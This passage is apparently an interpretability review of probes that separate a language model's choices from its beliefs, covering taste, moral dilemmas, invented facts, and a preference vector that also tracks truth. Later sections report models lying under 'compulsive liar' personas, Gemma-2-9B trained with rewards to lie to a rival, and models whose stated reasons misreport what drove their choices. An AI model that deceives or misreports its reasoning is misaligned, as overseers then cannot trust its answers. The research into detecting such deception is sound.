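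A lack of clear facts also makes the steering results harder to classify. When Cox and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 1.5B to approve of "telling on people", the model equated this with whistleblowing and called it commendable. The judge counted this as a false premise, because telling on someone usually concerns minor matters. But it could also be a generous description of the same behaviour. Actions on which annotators split evenly would be closer to questions without a right answer than actions such as "keeping things clean", which is also in the dataset.

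### The next candidate mentioned and the final answer

Written reasoning creates another problem for choice probes. To compare options in writing, a model has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe may therefore detect the option the model is about to mention, even if the model later rejects it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with invented logic puzzles that have several candidate answers. They kept the puzzles that the model solved correctly after first naming a wrong candidate. They then trained two probes of the same type on the activations just before that wrong name, one to predict the name that came next and one to predict the final answer.

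| Model | Next mention | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The guessing rate is higher for the next mention because that name is always one of the wrong candidates, which leaves one fewer possibility.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the final answer was right 18.2% of the time 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only the last position might conclude that the model had decided, when the probe could just be reading the next word.

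The low scores might also mean the probe was too weak to find the final answer. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. With a tenth of the full signal, its accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B rose to 31.7%, so it could have detected a fairly weak signal of that form. The model could still store its answer in another form that the probe misses.

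The opposite pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. Han and colleagues used a different probe, which reads all the text so far, and tested it where the next option letter differed from the final one. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next letter. Its advantage was already 40.2 points before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, which is good evidence that it reads something other than the correct answer.

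Han and colleagues can't say why the pattern reversed, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed together. They tried a matched comparison, but some of the probes failed to train. Their causal evidence is also limited. In an exploratory test on the puzzles, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without intervention. This suggests that what a model is about to mention can change without changing its final choice.

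This problem affects Cox and colleagues' results less, since their probe reads the colon before the reasoning begins. On sports questions, the next words are usually a premise, such as which sport Rooney plays, but on social questions the model may give its verdict almost immediately, as it did with "telling on people". The probe could then partly be reading an evaluation the model is about to write. Han and colleagues don't regard their own findings as evidence against the steering results.

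This overlap remains when the question has no right answer. If a model compares Emma and Ruth in writing before choosing, a probe placed just before "Emma" may only detect that this name comes next. Asking for the choice straight away has the same problem, because the next token is then also the final answer. A probe for choice would have to work at a point where the model is about to write something else, such as the name it will reject.

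## Questions without a right answer: taste, moral dilemmas and invented facts

Researchers have asked language models at least five kinds of multiple-choice question that have no correct option.

| Kind | Example | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Which of these two names do you prefer, Emma or Ruth? | Any fact that settles the choice | Popularity, sound, position |
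| Moral dilemma | A runaway car will hit an executive or an old woman. Which person should be sacrificed? | Any fact that settles the choice | Majority opinion, norms learned in training |
| Attribute profiles | Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, and drug B has medium efficacy and high safety. Which leads to the better outcome after five years? | An option that is better in every respect | A judgement about which drug really works better |
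| Invented things | In the sacred texts of the Zorban faith, which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage? | A true answer | An option that sounds true |
| Only wrong options | What is 0 + 0? (A) 1 (B) 4 | A true option | Knowledge of the right answer, and pressure to pick something |

A model may still represent one of the options as true, and then the question doesn't separate its choice from its belief.

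### Names, numbers and cities

Blumer and colleagues looked for patterns in models' choices of taste using 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated. They paired each item with two others and asked about every pair in both orders and in 50 wordings, for about 20,000 comparisons per model in each domain. The model had to reply with the item itself, not a letter.

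All five models preferred modern names. The name more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, while the name more common among babies born in 1960 won 34% to 42%. Names starting with a vowel beat other names 60% to 76% of the time. Both patterns favour Emma over Ruth. When the researchers used three random rankings to decide the same pairs, the name more common in 2020 won 47% to 51% of the time. The researchers also ran three of the models at several sampling temperatures, and making the sampling less random barely changed the results for names.

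Many of these features overlap, since a modern name may also contain more vowels. Blumer and colleagues therefore built minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and as little as possible in the others. Popularity in 2020 still had a large effect in these pairs. Multiples of ten were chosen in only 37% to 52% of their ordinary comparisons but much more often than chance in the minimal pairs, so other features of round numbers had probably made them less likely to be chosen.

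Some of the 50 wordings come close to having a right answer. One has the model choose the number with "a greater intrinsic value", and larger numbers do have greater values. Another has it choose which item it would "put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that comes first in the alphabet, which is sorting rather than taste. Only a few wordings have this problem, so they can't explain the general preference for larger numbers, but a researcher studying how models choose when no answer is right should leave them out.

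Gemini's list of supposedly fictional cities has a similar flaw, because it includes Rome, Athens and Constantinople. The model favoured the list's ancient cities under nearly all wordings and disfavoured names based on medieval trades, such as Weaver's Loom. A signal for whether a place exists could therefore help predict these choices, but fame is a likelier explanation because the model also favoured mythical places such as Atlantis.

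### Clear and ambiguous moral questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) divides moral questions into clear and ambiguous ones. Its dataset, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offers two actions. The researchers kept a clear scenario only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same action. In the ambiguous scenarios, both actions seem bad.

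Each of 28 models answered the scenarios in six forms, which combined three question styles with both orders of the two actions. On the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that the annotators preferred. On the ambiguous ones, most models were uncertain, but seven still had clear preferences, with an average split of roughly 80 to 20 between the two actions. Four of these seven, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, agreed closely with each other (all correlations were at least 0.75). For example, all four strongly preferred to refuse when a terminally ill mother asked for help to die.

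Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement. If so, a dilemma may have a standard answer for the model even if the people who wrote it consider it open, and the model might represent that answer as correct. Comparing clear and ambiguous scenarios is still useful because they are similar in format and subject but differ in how obvious the answer is.

### One ranking or several

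Preferences can be systematic without forming a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. For comparison, they asked which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders under four system prompts.

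Suppose a model gives each item a fixed score, adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher total. Write p(A, B) for how often it picks A over B. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then

p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule badly on one set of three people. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

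Limited sampling alone will cause some shortfalls, so Chawla and colleagues simulated how large they would be if each model had a single ranking. The actual shortfalls were larger in nearly every case, even with the wording and order held fixed. Averaged over all sets of three items, the excess was typically about 1 to 6 percentage points for jokes and 3 to 9 for dilemmas. A single ranking therefore doesn't describe the models' choices exactly, but it could still be a fair approximation. Similarly, when Blumer and colleagues took a majority vote over all 50 wordings in an earlier set of name comparisons, only 7% of the results contradicted the best single ranking they could find.

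Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Then A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. To estimate the rankings, they fitted a mixture in which ranking k, once selected, gives item i a probability of

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)

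of beating item j. The θs are the items' scores in that ranking, σ is the logistic function, and αₖ is the chance that the model just tosses a coin.

On the dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 in DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.89 is doubtful because the method allowed at most five rankings and was less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data. The mixture of rankings generally predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest on dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

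Several rankings can't fully explain the results, though. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the dilemmas failed the test for a single ranking, yet fitting the mixture turned up only one. The letters labelling the options may be partly responsible. According to the published procedure, Chawla and colleagues drew two random letters for each pair and kept them for all prompts and both orders. If a model prefers the letter Q to R, the item labelled Q has an advantage every time that pair comes up. Such advantages differ from pair to pair and could look like inconsistent preferences. The researchers didn't repeat their test using the same two letters for every pair.

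Models can be inconsistent about facts too. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings of city populations and 41st in its main one. So if a model's choices between jokes don't form a single ranking, that doesn't show it uses a different mechanism for jokes than for facts.

### Trade-offs between profiles

The weight given to each attribute in a choice is easier to recover when the researcher controls everything that distinguishes the options. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, described each option by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so neither was clearly better overall. The study used the same design for choices between policies and between software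 systems. It tested four models, each in versions with and without extended reasoning.

For each model, version and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. The probability of choosing option A is

p = σ(β₀ + Σ βf · df),

where df is A's level on attribute f minus B's, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The weight βf shows how much the attribute matters, and β₀ captures any general preference for whichever option is labelled A. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for adherence, and β₀ is 0. If A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, one level worse on safety and equal on durability, the sum is 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the model should choose A about 71% of the time.

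These regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on the new problems. A rule that gave all attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate. The models' answers also depended on what the attributes meant. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named the replacement as the most important attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

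The models' own explanations were a less reliable guide to what affected their choices. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one with the largest effect in the regression only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches occurred in 42.0% of cases where the top two attributes had similar effects, but in only 11.0% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated. Freedman and Toni also tested 314 mismatches by removing one attribute from the prompt. Removing the attribute with the largest effect in the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

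Although these choices have no answer key, they may not separate choice from belief. The prompt asks which drug best improves patients' outcomes over five years. The profiles contain too little information to settle this, but it is still a question about the world. A model could represent drug A as more effective and choose it for that reason.

### Invented facts that look true

Questions about invented things might seem safer, since there is no fact for the model to know. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. Each model wrote 20 questions per subject directly and another 20 about a textbook passage it had just invented, for a total of 8,840. For each question, it marked one of four options as correct. The models then answered each other's questions and their own, with the options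 shuffled and without seeing the passages.

Guessing would match the writer's answer 25% of the time. On the questions they answered, the models matched it 54% of the time when the writer had made up the question directly, and 86% when it had based the question on an invented passage. Among the direct questions, models did best on those written by themselves or a closely related model, but they also beat chance on questions from other companies' models.

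Surface clues explain part of this. For most writers, the marked answer was the longest option in over half of the questions based on a passage. Zhou and colleagues also tested four open models by taking the option each model scored as the most predictable reply to the question alone. This matched the writer's answer 32% to 34% of the time on direct questions and around half the time on questions from a passage. Three AI researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models. No single clue tested was enough to match the models' scores.

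The agreement probably comes from what the models learned by predicting text. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have had no training as assistants, did about as well as the assistant versions. But most models from before ChatGPT scored at or slightly above chance, even one with 20 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the training texts explain the agreement, but they could not test this because many developers don't publish them.

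This is a serious problem for using invented questions to study choice. A model that has learned what textbook claims usually look like may represent "directly proportional" as the true answer about a fictional property of quarks, just as it represents Mercury as the innermost planet. A truth probe could then predict the model's answer even though no answer is true. The model might also be recognising which option a question-writer would mark as correct, much as a student can guess well on a badly written test. The models' answers alone can't show which of these is happening. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing how models process imaginary and ordinary questions internally, which could tell the two apart.

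Real knowledge can also affect how a model answers a question about an invented fact. One published example is the question of which of nitrogen, carbon, oxygen and hydrogen is most likely to undergo "quantum tunneling" to form a compound with a noble gas. Although the reaction is invented, tunnelling is a real effect, and light atoms such as hydrogen tunnel most easily.

Models can still answer questions about invented concepts when they have the option to reject the question. Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option, that the question cannot be answered because the concept does not exist. On questions based on a passage, models chose this option much less often than they identified the passage as fictional when asked directly. A model may therefore be able to recognise a concept as invented and still pick an answer about it. It may be choosing an option it doesn't represent as true, or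 the question may look more real without the passage.

### When every option is wrong

Simple arithmetic largely avoids this uncertainty. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, asked questions such as "What is 0 + 0?" with two possible answers, and told the model to respond only with A or B. GPT-4o answered every question correctly when one of the options was right. When both were wrong, it never objected or gave the right answer unless the prompt warned that the answer might be missing. With that warning, it did so in only 0.9% of cases.

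When GPT-4o has to choose between 1 and 4 as the answer to 0 + 0, it very probably represents both as wrong, so it can't be choosing the option it believes. In questions about invented concepts, the model may represent an option as true even though nothing makes it true. Arithmetic questions with only wrong options are therefore a good test of whether a signal for choice remains when belief favours neither option.

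But the options may not be equally wrong. If the right answer is 0, a model could choose 1 over 4 because 1 is closer. Góral and colleagues measured whether models objected, not which wrong option they picked, so their results don't show whether models favor the closer number. In one variation, they replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini still picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base model Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. With unrelated nouns, neither option is closer to the right answer, but a model can still prefer one word to the other.

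Training a model as an assistant often makes it less likely to object to a question without a right answer. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected to 99% of the arithmetic questions, while the version trained on human preferences objected to 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after further training on preferences. People sometimes miss these questions too. In a test with 50 volunteers, the average participant noticed two of the three questions without a right answer, and 14 people noticed none.

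### What decides when truth does not

Position is the easiest influence to measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name in 82% of Blumer and colleagues' comparisons, while the other four models did so in 51% to 57%. Since every pair appeared in both orders, Haiku must have switched names when the order was reversed for at least 64% of pairs. A probe could predict 82% of Haiku's choices from position alone, but only 65% from which name was more common in 2020. GPT-5 Mini had almost no position bias with names but favored the second option with cities, choosing it 61% of the time.

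The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. All of these studies did this in some form except Zhou and colleagues', which shuffled the options. Showing both orders stops position from favouring any particular item, so it works well for finding which names a model prefers on average. It is not enough for training a probe, because each individual choice still depends on position. A researcher could keep only the pairs for which the same item wins in both orders, but that would discard most of Haiku's data and leave mainly its strongest preferences.

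A model can favour some answer letters over others, as Wiegreffe and colleagues found. Drawing new random letters for every prompt would keep this preference from always helping the same item. Blumer and colleagues avoided letters by asking for the item's name, but with that method, a probe just before the answer could simply be detecting the word the model is about to write.

Word frequency seems to matter little, at least for names. The name that was more common in the census overall was chosen only 45% to 52% of the time. But all the names in the study are very common, so the result doesn't show how a model would choose between a familiar name and a rare one. One way to deal with such influences is a regression like Blumer and colleagues', which estimates the effect of each feature while accounting for the others, but it can only include features that researchers think of.

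Human consensus is harder to remove. Chawla and colleagues also applied their method to human answers to the dilemmas. The most common ranking, covering 59% of comparisons, protected children and pregnant women. A second, covering 26%, instead protected doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembled the first (rank correlation 0.68), so its choices may depend on a belief about what most people prefer. Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings matched either human one, so this explanation doesn't hold for all models. Even the preference for modern names matches a kind of consensus, since it agrees with what recent parents chose.

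None of the studies fully controls for consensus. A study could use dilemmas on which people split evenly, or pairs of names that were equally common in every decade. Freedman and Toni chose objectives and attributes that they considered open to interpretation, which helps avoid an obvious answer but doesn't show whether people would agree on one.

The prompt can also suggest which answer the user wants. Chawla and colleagues told the model that it was a comedian in half of their prompts about jokes, so in those cases it may have chosen what a comedian would find funny. Scherrer and colleagues had to tell some models not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions. Any forced choice also includes a demand to choose, and some models comply even when the options are "chair" and "apple".

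Using many wordings reduces the influence of any one of them, but it can't remove a demand they all share, and it can hide how much a single answer depends on the wording. In Blumer and colleagues' earlier comparisons, 10% to 28% of choices conflicted with the best single ranking of names under nearly every individual wording, compared with 7% after the majority vote. A preference that is stable on average may therefore poorly predict what the model will choose on the one prompt whose activations a researcher is reading.

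## Choosing between tasks: a preference direction that also reads truth

Behavioural studies show that models choose consistently when no option is correct, but they don't show what inside a model produces those choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would rather do, using two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. These choices have no right answer, since writing a story is no more correct than solving an equation.

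The researchers wanted to know whether models represent options as good or bad, and whether the different personas a model can adopt share that representation. They weren't trying to separate choice from truth, but they also tested their probe on true and false statements, so the paper shows what a probe can pick up even when the choices it was trained on had no right answer.

### From choices to utilities

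Each prompt contained two tasks and an instruction to choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: real chatbot requests, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that bring a model's values into conflict.

Six thousand tasks form almost 18 million pairs, far too many to ask about. Gilg and colleagues therefore used a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had applied in *Utility Engineering* (2025). It gives each task a single number, its utility μ, and assumes that

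P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If a story has a utility of 1.2 and a summary has 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model should choose the story about 84% of the time. If both have the same utility, it should choose each half the time. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

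The method also selects which pairs to compare. It starts with random pairs, fits initial utilities, then picks new pairs whose utilities are close and whose tasks have had few comparisons. A pair with utilities 3 apart would add little information, because the model should pick the higher-utility task 99.9% of the time.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier forum post on the same project, used 10,000 tasks with about 15 comparisons each. Utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals. But giving each task a single utility assumes that the model's choices follow a single ranking, and Chawla and colleagues found that this holds only approximately for jokes and dilemmas. In the post, the fitted utilities predicted only about 87% of the choices.

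Gilg and colleagues showed the model each task on its own and recorded the residual-stream vector at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message (for Qwen, they used the last token of the prompt). They then trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from this vector. The probe's weights are the preference vector.

Because the probe reads one task at a time, it can't detect the letter or position the model is about to choose. A reader of the post suggested that the probe might only detect which task the model was about to write about. The author replied that the prompts used for the probe contain no choice.

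### Prediction and the text-encoder baseline

| Measure | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the utilities of unseen tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation on topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in how often the model picks a task when steering goes from against it to towards it | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A probe could do well on the first measure just by recognising topics because, according to the post, Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. The second measure makes this harder by requiring the probe to rank tasks on a topic that was not in its training data.

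Gilg and colleagues also trained a baseline probe to predict the same utilities from the vectors of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A text encoder turns a passage into a vector representing its content, but it doesn't choose between tasks. The baseline did worse than the probes trained on either language model, and the gap was larger on unseen topics.

The choice of encoder matters a lot. The post first used one with 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. After a reader called this comparison unfair, the author tried the much larger Qwen encoder, which came close to the 0.63 scored by the base version of Gemma. Much of what predicts Gemma's preferences can therefore be found in the text of the task, without access to Gemma's activations. The researchers also acknowledge that the encoder probe may have learned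 something about value, since they trained it on utilities.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector affects choices by adding it at every token of one task and subtracting it at every token of the other. They measured the strength as a fraction of the activations' average length. At layer 23 of Gemma, the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time at a strength of −0.06 and about 99% at +0.06. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

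Steering only one of the tasks produced about half this swing. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down worked much better than pushing it up, perhaps because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly.

The forum post had found a far smaller effect. Steering at a strength of 0.03 changed the choice by about 17 percentage points on 300 pairs for which Gemma didn't always pick the same task. Neither source explains the difference, but the choice of layer may be one reason. The post used a vector trained at layer 31, while the paper found that steering worked best at layers 17 to 26. The selection of pairs may also have mattered, because the post combined both orders when deciding which pairs were borderline. A pair therefore counted as borderline if Gemma always picked whichever task came first, and weak steering towards one task might not overcome that bias.

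Steering hardly worked on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. The test covered only ten pairs, but much stronger steering didn't help. Like GPT-OSS, Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make steering along a single direction less effective.

Even on Gemma, the vector isn't essential to choosing, although it can evidently push a choice either way. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, compared with only 75% to 96% when they removed a random direction. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over many directions, and that a random one may overlap with some it uses. Still, the control is hard to interpret, because it is surprising that removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the one that predicts preferences.

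The researchers also have tentative evidence about where Gemma stores its choice. They showed it the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the end-of-turn vector from one run to the other. Copying it at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of cases. Copying it at a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34, later than the layers where steering the tasks' own tokens works. The model may therefore evaluate each task before it chooses between them. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt found a similar order in quizzes, where models score the options before they select a letter.

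### When the preferences change

A preference probe should score a task differently when the model's preference for it changes. Gilg and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "you adore cheese". On tasks about the topic in the prompt, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. The correlation was still 0.86 when the prompt expressed an attitude to cheese but the task was, for example, a mathematics problem about cheese.

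In a more demanding test, the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and wrote answers that fulfilled each request. At the end of these answers, the probe normally scored the harmful one in each pair 4.52 points lower than the harmless one. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful one 1.15 points higher.

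The text encoder also saw the persona prompt, but it still scored the harmful requests lower, by 3.23 points normally and by 1.01 under the evil persona. This is the paper's best evidence that the preference vector reflects more than the content of the conversation. But on Qwen, and on Gemma when the probe read the end of the user's message, the difference in the probe's scores shrank without reversing.

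### The probe on true and false statements

In the most relevant test, Gilg and colleagues took about 500 true and 500 false statements from CREAK, a dataset of commonsense claims. They kept only claims that both models had judged correctly all three times, so the correct answer should nearly always be the one the models believe. They presented each statement both in a request to say it and as an answer already given to a question, and applied the probe at the end of each message.

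The probe was trained without truth labels, but it separated true statements from false ones well, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

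The text encoder did about as well on the statements. So a probe trained to predict Gemma's preferences can separate true statements from false ones even without access to Gemma's activations. Some of the effect must therefore come from a link between the features that make a task attractive to Gemma and the features that distinguish true statements from false ones.

This link has at least three possible explanations. Gemma may prefer saying true things. It may represent truth and preference along one general direction for "good". Or the probe may have combined two separate signals because both help predict utilities.

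### A preference for saying true things

A model trained to be honest might prefer the task of saying "Paris is in France" to the task of saying "Paris is in Italy". In that case the probe would be measuring preference, as intended, and its output would depend on truth only because the model's preferences do. This is consistent with the shared selector, in which truth is one of several inputs to a choice.

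The results under instructions to lie agree with this. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, the effect size measured at the end of the user's message went from +1.9 to −1.84. False statements scored higher than true ones, as we would expect if the liar prefers them. Under an unrelated persona called Aura, which claims to have feelings, true statements still scored higher, but by less. The lying prompts had smaller effects on Qwen.

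But a probe for truth can reverse in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues' first factuality probe, also in Gemma 3 27B, reversed under opposite-day instructions, as did a direction they trained on ethics questions. The reversal under lying instructions therefore doesn't show that a probe measures preference.

Results from the text encoder weaken this evidence further. When the conversation included an instruction to lie, the encoder probe's scores for true and false answers also reversed, so a probe's scores could reverse just because a false statement fits a conversation with a liar. The encoder probe's scores did not reverse for harmful requests under the evil persona, which is why that result is evidence about Gemma's own activations.

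Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, show that a prompt to lie can change much else inside a model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and broke the activations down into features. The features were similar under truthful and neutral instructions but shifted substantially under deceptive ones, mostly in the early and middle layers. Any of these shifts could reverse the output of a probe trained without deceptive instructions.

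Long and colleagues could still predict the model's "True" or "False" output under all three instructions. They infer that the model preserves the facts and changes its answer at a late stage. But they trained separate probes for each instruction, so a probe trained under the deceptive instruction could have predicted the output by reading the truth and reversing it, or by reading the planned answer.

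Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains this ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game calls for are the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be reading either one. With a rival they are opposites, so if the probe's AUC is 0.1 when scored against the truth, it must be 0.9 when scored against the required answer.

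Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value on rivals, while a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the value openly, so the probe may have detected a copy of it from the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that activations can contain a truth signal even when a probe's predictions are reversed.

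Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe only on the default assistant, which tends to treat true, helpful and appropriate answers alike. When a lying prompt separates these qualities and the probe's score reverses, we can't tell from the reversal which one the score tracked before.

A reversal can also depend on the probe. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using one wording of the instructions. One probe was trained on that wording and the other on a different wording. Both were perfectly accurate on allies, but their AUCs for the true value on rivals were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Testing several preference probes trained on different sets of tasks would show whether the reversal in Gemma is more reliable than this.

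### A general direction for "good"

Gemma might instead represent good tasks, good deeds and true statements in partly the same way. The preference vector would then separate true from false even if the model had no preference for saying true things.

Some results suggest that the vector is general, since it predicts preferences on unseen topics and responds to both harm and truth. When the researchers removed it from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on unseen ones. Many directions therefore carry information about particular kinds of task, while the part of preference that generalises seems to lie mostly along one direction.

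In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the stronger claim that a single direction in Qwen2.5-14B's activations represents both what is good and what is true. They gave the model 175 value statements, such as one on whether abortion should be legal, and asked it to support or oppose each. The direction along which its activations varied most accounted for 26.3% of the variation at layer 28 and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. They call this direction the Valence-Assent Axis.

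They then used simple claims about alphabetical order to find a separate direction for truth. The claims' positions along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995, but two quite different directions could give a similar result. Suppose true claims sit at +10 and false ones at −10 on both directions, with unrelated noise of size 1 on each. The correlation would be 0.99 because of the large gap between the groups, even though nothing else about the directions matches.

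Their steering results are better evidence. Steering the model along the axis changed its verdicts on facts, although they had found the axis using only value statements. It also led the model to produce made-up reasons for its verdicts, much as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues. For example, the steered model wrote that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically because i comes before h.

But the model had to support or oppose the value statements and say yes or no to the factual ones. The axis could therefore represent agreement, which would affect both kinds of answer even if the model doesn't treat truth as a form of goodness. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because steering also affected choices between positive and negative words. Gilg and colleagues' probe is less open to this objection, since its training prompts didn't ask the model to agree with anything.

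Lu and colleagues also tested a choice with no right answer and no obviously better option. Steering along the axis had no significant effect on whether the model picked "apple" or "banana". They pushed the model towards "good" in general, which favours neither fruit, so the axis could still play a part in neutral choices. Gilg and colleagues instead raised the value of one task and lowered that of the other. Doing the same with the two fruits would test whether steering along the axis can determine a neutral choice.

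Gemma 3 27B also seems to confuse different kinds of good. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared how people and models rated 68 sentences for morality and for grammar. The sentences described good and bad deeds, each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but Gemma's correlated at 0.40. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children −3.77 out of 10 for grammar.

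When Cho and colleagues reversed the models' moral direction, the models rated grammar and price more accurately, so the moral signal had been interfering with those judgements. The interference was mostly one-way. Gemma's moral ratings correlated closely with people's and were almost unrelated to grammar. This looks more like moral value affecting other judgements than a single scale for everything good. The study didn't include truth, so it supports a general "good" direction only indirectly.

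### Two signals in one probe

The preference vector could also contain a separate truth component. Training favors any signal that helps the probe predict utility, and truth might help even though no choice has a correct answer. Gemma's least preferred tasks include a request for false claims about herbal supplements and one for fake videos of satisfied customers. A signal for falsehood would help a probe give these tasks low scores.

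Suppose the activations contain a preference score p and a perpendicular truth score t, and the probe learns p + 0.5t. If a true and a false statement are equally attractive but their truth scores differ by 2, the probe will score them 1 point apart. Steering along p + 0.5t could change the model's choice solely by changing p, so successful steering doesn't show that truth affects the choice.

Harmful requests are unlikely to be the only source of such a truth signal. When Gilg and colleagues retrained the probe without the collection of harmful requests, its direction barely changed (cosine similarity 0.96 with the original). Leaving out Alpaca, the collection of short instructions, changed it more (0.71). Testing these retrained probes on the true and false statements would show which tasks produce the separation.

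The reversal under the liar persona is evidence against one version of the mixture, in which the truth signal stays the same whatever the persona. Write P and T for the parts of the effect size that come from preference and from such a truth signal. If the liar persona exactly reverses the preference, then

P + T = 1.9 and −P + T = −1.84.

This gives T = 0.03, so almost none of the separation would come from the truth signal. The calculation assumes that the liar's preference for falsehood is as strong as the assistant's preference for truth, and that the spread of the scores doesn't change. It doesn't rule out a truth signal that itself reverses, like the one Lampinen and colleagues first found.

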